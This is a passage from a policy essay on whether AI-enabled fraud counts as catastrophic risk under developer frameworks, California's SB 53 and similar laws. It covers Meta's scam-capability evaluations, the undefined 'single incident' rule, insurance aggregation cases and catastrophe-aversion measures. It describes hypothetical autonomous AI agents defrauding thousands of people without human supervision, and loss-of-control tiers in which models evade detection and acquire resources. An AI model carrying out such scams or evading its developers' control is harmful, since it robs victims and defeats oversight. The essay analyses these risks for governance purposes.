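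| DeepSeek V3 | 41.2 | 100% |

Muse Spark's small lead may not be real. A length limit cut off half of Kimi's answers, and Meta used a newer model as judge and victim for Muse Spark than for the others. A more basic problem is that the test limited conversations to five turns, which is very short for "long form" fraud. The week-long trial by Gressel and colleagues was much closer to real fraud.

Meta concluded that Muse Spark was not high risk for Cyber 3, because, according to Charlemagne's analysis, a marginal gain in social engineering would not produce the "step change" in scam operations that a catastrophe requires. This reasoning is reasonable for one model but weaker when every developer applies it to every release. If each new model raised scammers' takings by 10% over the models already available, eight releases would more than double them (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14), though no single release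 would look like a step change. Developers who add up small losses from fraud could therefore still miss a catastrophe if they assess each model's contribution separately.

The two later reports contain less about fraud. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a version of Muse Spark that reasons for longer and coordinates several AI agents. This version refused every prompt in the conversation test, so Meta gave it no capability score. The safeguards were switched on, so the refusals are good evidence about them, but they don't show what the model could do for a scammer who got around them. Meta ran an extra experiment to fill the equivalent gap for hacking, and found that repeated attempts by the ordinary Muse Spark did better than Muse Spark Contemplating at every budget, but it reported no such experiment for scams.

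According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), the next model scored 5.1 on the conversation test, compared with 1.2 for GPT-5.5, 7.1 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 13.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta describes the test as it did before and doesn't explain the fall from 57.3. A model that had become much better at hacking is unlikely to have lost most of its ability to deceive. Refusals may now count as zeros, since Gemini's score is close to the 13.1% of requests it complied with in April. But Meta says it excluded refused prompts from the scores, so the meaning of the 5.1 is unclear.

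In the same report, Muse Spark 1.1 solved 97% of a standard set of capture-the-flag hacking challenges within ten attempts, far above the 75% mark. It then completed one of ten simulated network attacks, succeeding once in 20 attempts. Meta could not rule out high risk for cybersecurity as a whole and added safeguards before the release, but its section on social engineering ends without a verdict on Cyber 3. The fraud test consisted only of conversation, even though Meta was giving outside developers access to the model with software tools, which a scammer would need to run accounts or move money.

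Much of the protection against scammers comes from the guardrails Meta runs around its models. In the April tests, they cut the share of successful scam requests from 68.8% to between 0.1% and 0.4%. Meta can also delay releasing features of a model that runs on its own servers. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), the company held back that model's maximum reasoning setting in September until it had finished more safety testing.

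Meta has no such control over Muse Spark Open, whose weights it published in October. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) advertises that the model can run on a powerful desktop computer. For open-weight releases, the framework requires Meta to consider offenders who retrain the model. For fraud, that means finding out how much the retrained model would help a scam operation, including with its accounts and money.

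## Can many small thefts be a "single incident" in law?

Each company writes its own definition of a catastrophic outcome, so Meta can include fraud while OpenAI leaves it out. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, sets one definition for all frontier developers, which includes fraud under the legal name "theft by false pretense". Such a theft counts only if a frontier model commits it without meaningful human supervision and losses from a single incident exceed $1 billion. The law does not define "incident". A long series of small thefts probably isn't a single incident, though the argument that it is one is stronger than it first looks.

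### California's definition, clause by clause

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a risk is catastrophic only if it satisfies every clause of the definition. The first requirement is a "foreseeable and material risk" from a frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model. The act sets no minimum probability.

The risk must be that this activity will "materially contribute" to the harm, though it doesn't have to be the only cause. The act has no general test of whether offenders could do the same with other tools, which makes the clause easier to meet than OpenAI's "net new" criterion. If a gang runs its scams on a frontier model, that model arguably contributes to the losses even if a free open-weight model would have worked as well.

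One exclusion does involve a comparison, because it covers information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model of any size). It covers a scam script that is already on a web forum, but not one whose only other source is a small open-weight model. The exclusion applies to information, so it wouldn't cover a model that carries out the scam itself.

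The harm can be more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion "in damage to, or loss of, property". Property can be tangible or intangible, which should cover bank balances and cryptocurrency. A section near the end of the act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, excludes "the loss of value of equity". If a fraud halves a bank's share price, the stolen money counts but the shareholders' paper losses don't. Someone tricked into signing over their shares would still have lost property.

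Finally, the harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". In the last case, the act must be a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft, "including theft by false pretense", if a human did it.

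Most scams fit the old legal term "theft by false pretense". In California, it requires a false statement, an intent to defraud, and an owner who hands over property because of the statement. It is hard to know whether a model has intentions in the sense criminal law requires. Under the act, we imagine that a human had done the same thing, which avoids some of that difficulty.

The supervision clause excludes most of the AI-enabled fraud described so far. In the scam compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied, chatbots only assisted human workers. If a compound stole $5 billion in one night this way, the theft would not meet the clause, because people would have supervised it throughout. The weapons clause has no such condition, so a model that assists a human attacker can meet it.

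The act also doesn't specify whose supervision counts. A criminal who starts an AI agent and checks its takings once a week is a human supervisor in the ordinary sense, but one could argue that "meaningful" supervision has to come from someone who might stop the harm. The ordinary sense seems closer to the text, though it oddly makes a theft less likely to count as catastrophic if the criminal manages the agent more carefully.

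### What the July draft would have covered

An earlier version of the bill was friendlier to the idea that fraud can be catastrophic. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on July 16, gives the definition as it then stood. These are the differences that bear on fraud:

| Part of the definition | July 2025 draft | Enacted in September 2025 |
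| --- | --- | --- |
| Financial harm | More than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | More than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property" |
| What the harm arises from | "A single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | "A single incident" |
| Human involvement in a theft | "Limited human intervention" | "No meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
| Name for fraud | "Theft by deception" | "Theft by false pretense" |

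The Legislature also lowered the threshold for deaths or serious injuries from more than 100 to more than 50, so it didn't narrow every part of the definition.

Dropping the word "money" probably isn't important for fraud, because lawyers ordinarily treat money as property and California's main theft statute lists it among the things a person can steal. The enacted phrase "loss of" property arguably describes a theft better than "damage to rights" did, since a theft victim loses the money but usually keeps the legal right to it.

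The change to the wording on human involvement matters much more. A criminal who checks an agent's takings once a week arguably intervenes only to a limited extent, so the July draft could have covered that case.

The biggest change for diffuse harm came when the Legislature removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct" from the July draft. Under that draft, a gang that used an autonomous agent to defraud thousands of people under one plan would have carried out one scheme, so its takings would have been added together.

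The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection didn't explain why. Its September analysis listed "narrowing and refining various definitions" among several changes that answered opponents' concerns. The drafters may have wanted to exclude slow harms or thought the extra words were redundant.

### The missing definition of "incident"

SB 53 also defines "critical safety incident", which developers must report to the state, but that definition does little to clarify what "incident" means. One kind of critical safety incident is harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", so the definition refers back to that of catastrophic risk.

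The text rules out the broadest way of counting incidents, which would treat everything offenders did with one model as a single incident. It says that the developer's deployment of the model contributes to the harm, and that the harm arises from an incident in which the model does something. The deployment and the incident are therefore separate, so thousands of unrelated scams don't become one incident just because one deployment made them possible.

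One operation with many victims is a harder case. The reporting rules suggest a narrow reading of "single incident", because a report must give "the date" of the critical safety incident. A single date fits an attack on a power grid better than six months of conversations. This is weak evidence, though, because a developer could give the date a long operation began.

The deleted words are stronger evidence. When legislators strike a phrase from a bill before passing it, courts often infer that they didn't want the law to cover what the phrase covered. SB 53 also lacks the kind of rule for adding up thefts that California legislators have written elsewhere. Under the state's Penal Code, prosecutors can combine the value of separate but related thefts, even from different victims, to reach the threshold for grand theft. They must show that the thefts came from "one intention, one general impulse,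 and one plan". The Legislature added this language in 2022 to settle how the rule applies.

A lawyer for the broad reading would begin with the act's instruction that it "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". The lawyer could then point out that hardly anyone has $1 billion to lose, so if each victim were a separate incident, the words "theft by false pretense" would have almost no effect. Courts try to avoid readings that leave words without effect. The lawyer could also cite the Penal Code as evidence that treating one plan as one crime is familiar in California law.

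The argument about empty words is weaker than it seems, because an agent could deceive a bank or an exchange into releasing billions at once. That would be rare, but the act is about rare events, and its findings name hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as the concerns. A court would probably hold that a fraud lasting months is a scheme and not a single incident. It might decide differently if an agent took the same amount from the same number of people over one weekend.

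No court has to settle this question soon. Only the Attorney General can sue under these provisions, for at most $1 million per violation. Every year the Department of Technology must recommend updates to three definitions that determine which models and developers the act covers, but it doesn't have to do so for "catastrophic risk". In practice, each developer decides what "incident" means when it writes its framework, and a narrow reading leaves it with less to assess.

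The act may also not protect employees who warn the state about fraud. Its whistleblower chapter uses a slightly wider definition of catastrophic risk, which covers all of a frontier developer's foundation models, not only the largest, so a small voice model could qualify. But the chapter protects an employee responsible for critical safety risks only if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken the act or that a catastrophic risk creates "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety". Even large-scale theft isn't obviously a danger to health or safety.

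### Where OpenAI puts theft by an AI agent

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adopts SB 53's thresholds and its single-incident rule. It gives such risks only as examples of what it covers, so OpenAI can still assess other severe harms. The framework doesn't define "incident" either.

OpenAI sorts these risks into four categories: cyber offense, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The loss of control category includes both models that evade their developers and autonomous conduct that would be theft if a human did it. This grouping follows from the act, since a theft that no human supervises is a kind of lost control. But it means OpenAI looks for this kind of theft with tests designed for something else.

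The loss-of-control category has three tiers. At the second, a model works about as well as an expert on long projects and can reliably evade detection. At the third, it surpasses the best experts on most complex projects and can acquire resources against active resistance. Deceiving people for money does not appear in any of the tiers. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory except where they concern AI self-improvement.

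A simple scam agent might never reach even the second tier, because the scale measures software engineering and stealth. The models in Squire's furniture scam needed no special skill at hiding from their developers. If someone left such an agent running for months, it would still commit theft by false pretense without supervision, which is the conduct California's definition covers.

The loss-of-control category does not cover a person using OpenAI's models to run scams. The closest other category is harmful manipulation, which OpenAI treats as a mostly political risk.

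### The same sentence in other American laws

New York's original test was broader. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as passed in June 2025, covered "critical harm" of at least $1 billion in damages to "rights in money or property", and its definition did not require a single incident. But according to the law firm Davis Polk, Governor Kathy Hochul approved the act that December on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the amending bill, replaced the original article with a new one.

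The new definition, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), matches California's almost word for word, including the single-incident rule and the clause on theft by false pretense. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated enforcement unit on November 17. The unit will have to interpret the same undefined word as its counterparts in California.

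Illinois has also copied the definition. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that one chamber sent to the other uses California's wording for the amount, the incident and the conduct. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the enacted definition "virtually identical" to those of the other two states. The law firm's summary lists "fraud" among the crimes, which is a fair paraphrase of theft by false pretense, but readers could take it to mean that the law covers fraud in general.

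The main bill in Congress with a dollar threshold is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on July 23 to set uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the same $1 billion threshold, single-incident rule and reference to theft by false pretense, and its definitions section doesn't define "incident". The bill was far from becoming law in September, when Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

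The single-incident rule would matter more under the bill than under the state laws because the bill, unlike those laws, would weigh a model's catastrophic risk against its benefits. Independent organizations would assess whether the largest developers reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, defined as one where a model's anticipated benefits outweigh that risk. A small benefit to each of 100 million users would count in full, while a small loss to each of a million fraud victims would count only if all the losses arose from a single incident. It's hard to see why diffuse harms should be left out if diffuse benefits can justify a release.

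Legislators may think of fraud as a separate subject. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Congress has considered bills on particular sectors and uses of AI, including financial scams, alongside its broader proposals. That approach makes sense for punishing scammers and setting duties on banks, but it leaves open whether anyone must test a new model for its usefulness in fraud before release.

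### Europe's test of reach

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines "systemic risk" without a dollar threshold, a minimum number of deaths or a single-incident rule. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Its effects must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model's developer to the companies that build products on it.

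Fraud fits parts of the AI Act's definition of systemic risk well. A model that millions of people can use to deceive others has reach, and the harm grows with the number of users and victims. The definition doesn't use the term "incident", so nobody has to decide whether the thefts form one event. The term appears in the Act's reporting rules, where a "serious incident" includes one that leads to serious harm to property, but the rules don't set a figure for that harm.

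In Europe, the cause of the harm is a bigger obstacle than whether it consists of many small thefts, because the law requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. Small open-weight models already seem to do much of what text scammers need. If they do it as well as the leading models, the developer of a leading model can argue that fraud isn't specific to that model's capabilities. The argument is weaker for an agent that runs a whole scam by itself for months, because a small model may not be able to do that.

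Developers can voluntarily follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show they comply with the act. Every developer who signs its safety chapter must assess four listed systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Fraud isn't on the list by name.

Harmful manipulation comes close to covering fraud, however. The Code describes it as the strategic distortion of people's behavior or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. It highlights conversations with many turns in which people can't reasonably detect the influence, which describes a long investment scam well. But the harms the Code mentions are to democratic processes and fundamental rights, and a gang that targets one pensioner at a time may not be "targeting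 large populations", even if it eventually reaches thousands.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also serves as its public summary for the Code, takes the political reading of manipulation. OpenAI also believes that monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing before release. Another developer could interpret the Code's existing text as including financial deception in the same category.

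Developers must also look beyond the four listed risks and consider five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code gives economic security as one example. Developers then weigh features such as how quickly a harm can happen and whether it is reversible. These features resemble OpenAI's timing criterion, but in the Code they only count in favor of calling a risk systemic, so a slow harm can lack them and still qualify. The EU's rules therefore allow a developer to treat diffuse fraud as a systemic risk but don't require it.

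### How insurers decide when many losses are one

Insurers have argued for decades about when many losses are one, because large sums depend on the answer. A policy often has a deductible, an amount the policyholder must bear before the insurer pays anything. Suppose a company faces N claims of size ℓ, and the deductible is D. If each claim is a separate loss, the insurer pays

N × max(ℓ − D, 0).

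If all the claims count as one loss, the insurer pays

max(N × ℓ − D, 0).

With 25,000 claims of $40,000 and a deductible of $1 million, the insurer pays nothing if each claim is a separate loss and $999 million if they all count as one. The single-incident rule in SB 53 has the same structure, with a $1 billion threshold in place of the deductible. Insurance policies often also cap what the insurer pays per loss, which reverses the two sides' interests. The policyholder then wants the claims treated as many losses, each with its own cap, and the insurer wants them treated as one.

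The parties therefore choose the unifying words carefully. In *Axa Reinsurance v Field* (1996), the House of Lords had to decide whether two such expressions meant the same thing. Investors in the Lloyd's insurance market had lost heavily and sued the agencies whose underwriters had managed their business negligently. The agencies' insurance policies grouped losses by "originating cause", while the insurers' own reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, grouped them by "event". The House of Lords held that the two expressions had different meanings.

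Lord Mustill explained that an event happens "at a particular time, at a particular place, in a particular way". A cause is a much broader concept. It can be "a continuing state of affairs" or something that fails to happen. He thought the word "originating" opened up "the widest possible search for a unifying factor" in the history of the losses. An underwriter's poor understanding of the business could therefore be the originating cause of years of bad decisions, but it isn't an event.

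*Spire Healthcare v Royal & Sun Alliance*, a 2022 Court of Appeal decision, shows how broadly the looser wording can apply. Ian Paterson, a breast surgeon, harmed hundreds of patients at private hospitals over many years, some by operating unnecessarily and others by leaving behind tissue he should have removed. The hospitals' policy capped payment at £10 million for all claims attributable to "one source or original cause". The trial judge found two causes, one for each kind of surgery, which would have doubled the payment. The Court of Appeal found only one, holding that Paterson's dishonesty and disregard for his patients' welfare, among other factors, could unify all the claims.

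Each of Paterson's operations happened on a separate day to a separate patient, like the thefts in a long fraud. The operations would have been very hard to combine under "event" wording, but his conduct was enough to link them under "original cause" wording.

In ordinary English, "incident" is much closer to "event" than to "originating cause". The July draft's "scheme, or course of conduct" lies between the two. It would have grouped the thefts in one criminal's plan, but not thefts linked only by a general state of affairs, such as weak bank security. The Legislature replaced this fairly broad phrase with a narrow one, and commercial lawyers would expect that change to matter.

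These cases are only an analogy, because they concern English contracts and California courts don't have to follow them when reading a statute on AI. The parties to an insurance contract agreed on the wording and a price for it, so a judge tries to give each side what it bargained for. A judge reading SB 53 has to consider the act's public purposes, and the Legislature's instruction to construe it liberally has no counterpart in the insurance cases.

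### Three cases

The definition gives different answers for the complaints in the FBI's 2025 data, an imagined fraud by an AI agent, and the largest theft of 2026:

| Case | More than $1 billion? | Single incident? | No meaningful human supervision? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22,364 complaints that mention AI (2025) | No: $893 million reported | No | Unlikely in most cases |
| An agent takes $40,000 from each of 25,000 people | Not quite: exactly $1 billion | Doubtful over months, arguable over a weekend | Yes, if the offender leaves it alone |
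| Theft from Binance (October 2026) | Yes: about $6.3 billion | Yes | Probably not |

The 22,364 complaints that the FBI labeled because they mention AI would fail even if they all formed one incident, since their reported losses fall $107 million short of $1 billion. Adding estimated losses for victims who never report could easily push the total over $1 billion, but it wouldn't connect the losses, because unrelated offenders took the money using different tools and stories. Even the loose insurance wording would be hard to apply, because the losses have only a mention of AI in common, whereas the claims in *Spire* all involved one surgeon. If the complaints were grouped by gang, as the July draft would have allowed, no gang could have reached $1 billion in reported losses, since the total for all the complaints is below that.

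The imagined operation, in which an agent steals $40,000 from each of 25,000 victims, is the best test of what "incident" means. The loss per victim is close to the average reported in the complaints that mention AI, and the number of victims is about a third of the number of people who complained to the FBI about investment scams in 2025. The total is exactly $1 billion, and the act requires more than that, so we add one more victim.

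Collecting and laundering 25,000 large payments without human help would be much harder for the agent than covering the cost of the conversations. If one person in a thousand paid, the agent would need about 25 million conversations, which would cost $375,000 at Squire's price of 1.5 cents each. Long investment scams need far more text, but even at a hundred times that price, the conversations would cost less than 4% of the takings.

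If the agent managed it, and the offender gave it one instruction and then left it alone, the operation would meet every clause except perhaps the single-incident rule. Under the July draft, it would have been one scheme. Insurers using "originating cause" wording would also treat it as one, since the instruction led to every theft. Under "event" wording, six months of separate conversations with people in different places would probably count as 25,001 events. If all the thefts happened in a single weekend, lawyers could argue over whether they were one event, because they would share a time, a method and a purpose, but not a place.

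A developer has to consider this question before release, because the act concerns foreseeable risks. If it reads "incident" broadly, it should check whether its new model could run such an operation, but under a narrow reading it can leave the scenario out of its assessment, even if it expects the losses to exceed $1 billion.

The Binance theft, by contrast, was a single incident on almost any reading. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean hacking group (The Record, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). The loss is more than six times California's threshold, and it should count because cryptocurrency is intangible property.

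The theft probably fails the conduct requirement. According to Futurism's November report on Binance's investigation, the hackers prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. Those steps show close human direction. The theft might still qualify if the tool had carried out the decisive part without human control, but hackers who hijack a tool normally control it.

The clause on evading control might also cover this case, but only on a strained reading. Although Binance, the tool's user, had lost control of it, the clause covers a model that evades control, and here people seem to have taken control from outside. The act would also apply only if the tool ran on a frontier model.

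How much of the $6.3 billion loss is attributable to AI depends on what the tool contributed. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the tool belonged to Binance and was the only new element in the attack. Segal said the other steps needed no AI. If the hackers could have done the same damage through an employee's stolen account, almost none of the loss is attributable to AI, but most of it could be if the tool had access that no single employee had. Even then, the loss would come as much from the powers Binance had given the tool as from the model's abilities, and a developer testing the model before release would have had little chance of finding that weakness.

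## Is one large loss worse than many small ones of the same total?

A single-incident rule makes sense only if $1 billion lost in one event deserves more attention than $1 billion lost in 25,000 thefts. Under the standard measure of risk, the two losses count equally. There are good reasons to depart from that measure, but some of them would give the thefts more weight.

### Expected loss

The standard measure is expected loss. We multiply the size of each possible loss by its probability and add up the results:

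expected loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ.

A 1% chance of a $100 billion theft has an expected loss of $1 billion, the same as a certain loss of $1 billion to ordinary scams. It makes no difference whether the money leaves one account or 25,000, or whether the losses take a night or a year.

Governments mostly assess safety policies using standard cost-benefit analysis. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016), a review of research on how people judge disasters, explains that this method multiplies the expected number of deaths by a fixed value per life. It adds nothing extra when many people die in one event.

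They also discuss an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that makes this look wrong. One environmental problem has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, while another will certainly kill 200. Both have 200 expected deaths. Sunstein would deal with the one-in-a-million risk first, because he thinks losing about two-thirds of the American population would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people.

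His reasoning is persuasive for a loss that could end a society, but it has little bearing on a loss of $1 billion, which is about $3 per American. Anyone who would rather prevent one loss of that size than many small ones with the same total needs a different argument.

### Giving large events extra weight

Catastrophe aversion means treating one large loss as worse than many small losses with the same total. A simple way to express it is to raise the size of each event, N, to a power α before multiplying by its probability, p:

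weighted loss = Σ pN^α.

An α of 1 gives the expected loss. An α above 1 gives large events more weight than their share of the losses. An α below 1 gives them less, which Rheinberger and Treich call catastrophe acceptance.

Compare one certain loss of $1 billion with 25,000 certain losses of $40,000. The single loss has a weight of (25,000 × 40,000)^α, and the small losses together have a weight of 25,000 × 40,000^α. Dividing the first by the second leaves 25,000^(α−1), so the comparison depends only on the number of losses and on α:

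| α | Weight of the single loss, relative to the 25,000 | Where the value comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.84 | 0.2 | Estimate from choices about road deaths |
| 1 | 1 | Expected loss |
| 1.2 | 7.6 | Chosen to show mild aversion |
| 2 | 25,000 | Strict limits on industrial accidents |

Engineers use the last value in some safety limits. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter, describes limits under which an accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times less likely. Applied to money, that value would make the single theft 25,000 times as important as the others combined, which is implausible. But even a value slightly different from 1 makes a large difference when there are so many losses.

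To use the index, we still have to decide what counts as one event. Suppose 25 gangs committed the 25,000 thefts and we treat each gang's takings as one loss of $40 million. At α = 1.2, the single $1 billion loss then counts only 1.9 times as much as the thefts combined. If one gang committed them all, the two count equally. The aggregation rule can therefore change the result as much as the choice of α.

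California's threshold also discounts small losses more than any version of this index does. Ten separate $900 million incidents would cause $9 billion in losses, but the statute's definition would give them no weight because none exceeds $1 billion. The index would still give them some weight, even with a high α. Catastrophe aversion can justify giving large events extra weight, but ignoring smaller ones needs a further reason.

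Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, argued against using any formula of this kind, partly because accidents are also signals of future trouble. The point about signals applies well to fraud. The first theft by an AI agent that found, deceived and robbed someone without human help might cost $9,000, but we would learn much more about future fraud from it than from another $9 million lost to the old methods.

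### Fairness and public opinion

In *Equity and Public Risk*, Keeney (1980) showed that a preference for balancing the risk of death between people conflicts with catastrophe aversion, though one might expect a fair-minded person to hold both attitudes.

Suppose we must divide a 20% risk of death between two people. If one person bears all of it, there is a 20% chance of one death and no chance of two. If each bears an independent 10% risk, there is an 18% chance of one death and a 1% chance of two. The expected number of deaths is 0.2 in both cases. The second arrangement is fairer, but it creates a chance that both people die. Keeney proved that anyone who consistently prefers balanced risks must accept a greater chance of very bad outcomes.

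Rheinberger and Treich point out that the proof assumes the risks are independent. This assumption may be roughly true of scams by unrelated gangs, but not of thefts by one AI agent that either works against almost everyone or fails.

One experiment suggests that people care about sharing risk equally. Participants had to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders threatened by a disease. Equal doses would leave everyone with a 10% risk of dying. Giving it all to 50 people would leave them with a 5% risk and the others with 15%. Either way, the expected number of deaths was ten. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal doses, although this made a very high death toll slightly more likely.

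Surveys have found little general demand for catastrophe aversion. Of the 19 results on deaths in Rheinberger and Treich's table of the evidence, 13 point to catastrophe acceptance, three to aversion, and three to neither. In one study, 222 people compared 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground with the same number in separate accidents. Only 20% thought the single accident was worse, while 67% thought the separate accidents were.

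Some studies do find that people are averse to large death tolls. In *Equity and Public Risk*, Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) asked 118 people to choose between the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of 100 and an independent 1% risk of death for each member. One hundred chose the certain death, the option that ruled out more than one death. In a later replication, however, 42 of 53 people preferred the gamble. A study of nuclear accidents also found aversion to large tolls, perhaps because people especially dread such accidents.

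These surveys are weak evidence about fraud. The choices were hypothetical, most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, and none involved stolen savings. Small changes in wording can also reverse the answers. In one problem about a disease that threatens 600 people, 72% of respondents chose the safe option when the outcomes were described as lives saved, but 78% chose the gamble when the same outcomes were described as deaths.

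Experiments with real money are more relevant to fraud. In one that Rheinberger and Treich cite, people were willing to pay more to insure against a loss that might strike them alone than against one that would strike others at the same time. If that holds outside the laboratory, people mind a loss more when those around them escape it, which is usually a fraud victim's situation.

Public opinion doesn't settle what a government or a developer ought to do. People may accept rare large losses partly because of what psychologists call numbing, where they feel little difference between 1,000 deaths and 10,000. That would be a failure of imagination, not a considered judgment. Participants in one study gave a reason that deserves more respect. They said the planner should answer for repeated small accidents, but excused rare large ones as chance. A company that can predict thousands of thefts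 from its model's past misuse has less of an excuse than one surprised by a freak event.

### When a concentrated loss does more damage

The better argument for worrying about large events is that they can cause damage beyond the original loss. A sudden loss can overwhelm the people who would normally respond, set off failures elsewhere, and leave no time to adapt. Rheinberger and Treich add that an extreme event may disable the institutions that deal with losses, such as courts and insurers.

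This argument doesn't need an α above 1. If a $1 billion theft causes another $3 billion in damage, ordinary expected loss counts the full $4 billion. The extra weight then depends on evidence about the damage instead of on an attitude to large losses, and fraud gets the same weight whenever it has the same effects.

Fraud could overwhelm the authorities' response if it came fast enough. If an AI agent defrauded 25,000 people in one weekend, the FBI's recovery team would face more than six times as many cases as it handled in all of 2025, while the money was still being transferred. Spread over a year, the same frauds would add about 70 complaints a day to the roughly 3,000 the FBI already receives, and the system would cope about as well as it does now.

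Many small losses are less likely than one large loss to cause knock-on failures. A bank that lost $2 billion overnight might be unable to pay other banks, and frightened depositors might withdraw their money. If 25,000 households each lost $40,000, they would spend less and some might lose their homes, but the losses would be spread across customers of different banks in different places. Most of the banks would stay sound because their customers would bear the loss. A law requiring banks to repay victims would help the victims but would also concentrate the losses in a few banks. Even then, $1 billion shared among large banks would be unlikely to make any of them fail.

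Slow fraud also gives people time to adapt, which is largely why it fails OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion. Families, for example, can agree on a password for emergencies. But offenders adapt too, and a new AI model can suddenly make a defense ineffective.

The most serious possibility is that fraud destroys trust in a system many people rely on. Suppose hundreds of banks identify customers by voice, and a cheap tool learns to imitate anyone from a short recording. Unrelated gangs would commit the thefts, but they would all exploit the same broken check. Banks might have to abandon voice identification before they had a replacement, and honest customers could lose access to their accounts. This would resemble an infrastructure failure more than a crime wave, and it could happen quickly even if the thefts had built up slowly.

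The cost of lost trust could exceed the amount stolen. If 200 million adults each spent an extra hour a year proving who they were, and an hour was worth $20, that would cost $4 billion a year. If trust collapsed and people stopped making certain payments, the cost could be far higher.

So far, there is little sign of such a collapse in trust. Losses recorded by the FBI tripled between 2021 and 2025, yet Americans went on banking by phone and sending money online. This is only mildly reassuring, because trust might hold until a particular check fails and then collapse all at once. But someone who wants to treat fraud as catastrophic on this ground has to identify the shared system that would fail, since a large total is not enough.

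### Many events, few ruined people

A loss can be concentrated in one event or on a few people. The single-incident rule concerns only concentration in one event, but the harm to victims depends on how much of their own wealth they lose.

Economists often assume that welfare rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that each further dollar matters less the more someone has. If a person with wealth W loses x, the welfare loss is

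ln W − ln(W − x) = −ln(1 − x/W).

Suppose every victim starts with $200,000, and offenders take $1 billion in one of three ways:

| Loss per victim | Victims | Share of each victim's wealth | Total welfare loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 5,010 |
| $40,000 | 25,000 | 20% | 5,580 |
| $160,000 | 6,250 | 80% | 10,060 |

The units are meaningful only for comparison. Taking $160,000 from each of 6,250 people does twice as much harm as taking $1,000 from each of a million, though the total stolen is the same. The difference between the first two rows is much smaller, because the logarithm is nearly a straight line until a loss becomes a large part of someone's wealth.

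The victims' starting wealth can matter more than their number. If the 25,000 people who lose $40,000 had started with only $50,000, the total welfare loss would be about 40,200, more than seven times the figure in the table. That ratio is almost the same as the extra weight that α = 1.2 gives to a single $1 billion event. However, losing everything counts as an infinite welfare loss in this model, even though most people would still have a pension, wages or relatives to help them.

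Now suppose that hackers steal $1 billion from an exchange in one night, and a million customers with $200,000 each share the loss equally. Each loses $1,000, for a total welfare loss of 5,010. This theft easily counts as a single incident, while 25,000 separate frauds of $40,000 probably don't, yet the theft does less direct harm to its victims. The comparison would change if the exchange's collapse spread to other companies, but the concern would then be the spread rather than the loss of all the money at once.

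Real fraud losses are more concentrated than those in the middle row of the table, since a small minority of victims lose most of the money. Neither a dollar total nor a rule about incidents captures this concentration.

### Suicide and ill health

Log utility also leaves out what fraud does to victims' health. In 2025, the FBI warned investment scam victims and referred about 1% of them for suicide intervention. These people had often believed they were getting rich with the help of a friend or partner, then learned from an investigator that neither the money nor the relationship was real.

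That figure leaves out any victims whose danger the FBI didn't notice. To measure the effect properly, researchers would have to compare victims with similar people who hadn't been defrauded. Loneliness, illness and debt can make someone easier to deceive, so they may come before a scam as well as after it.

Deaths would do as much harm as the financial losses if about one victim in 180 died. This estimate uses a value of about $8 million for one statistical life, which Rheinberger and Treich give as the figure the US Environmental Protection Agency was then using. For people with $200,000 each, that is about 40 units on the welfare scale used above. If 1% of the 25,000 victims became suicidal and a tenth of those died, the 25 deaths would add 1,000 units to the 5,580 from the lost money, an increase of 18%.

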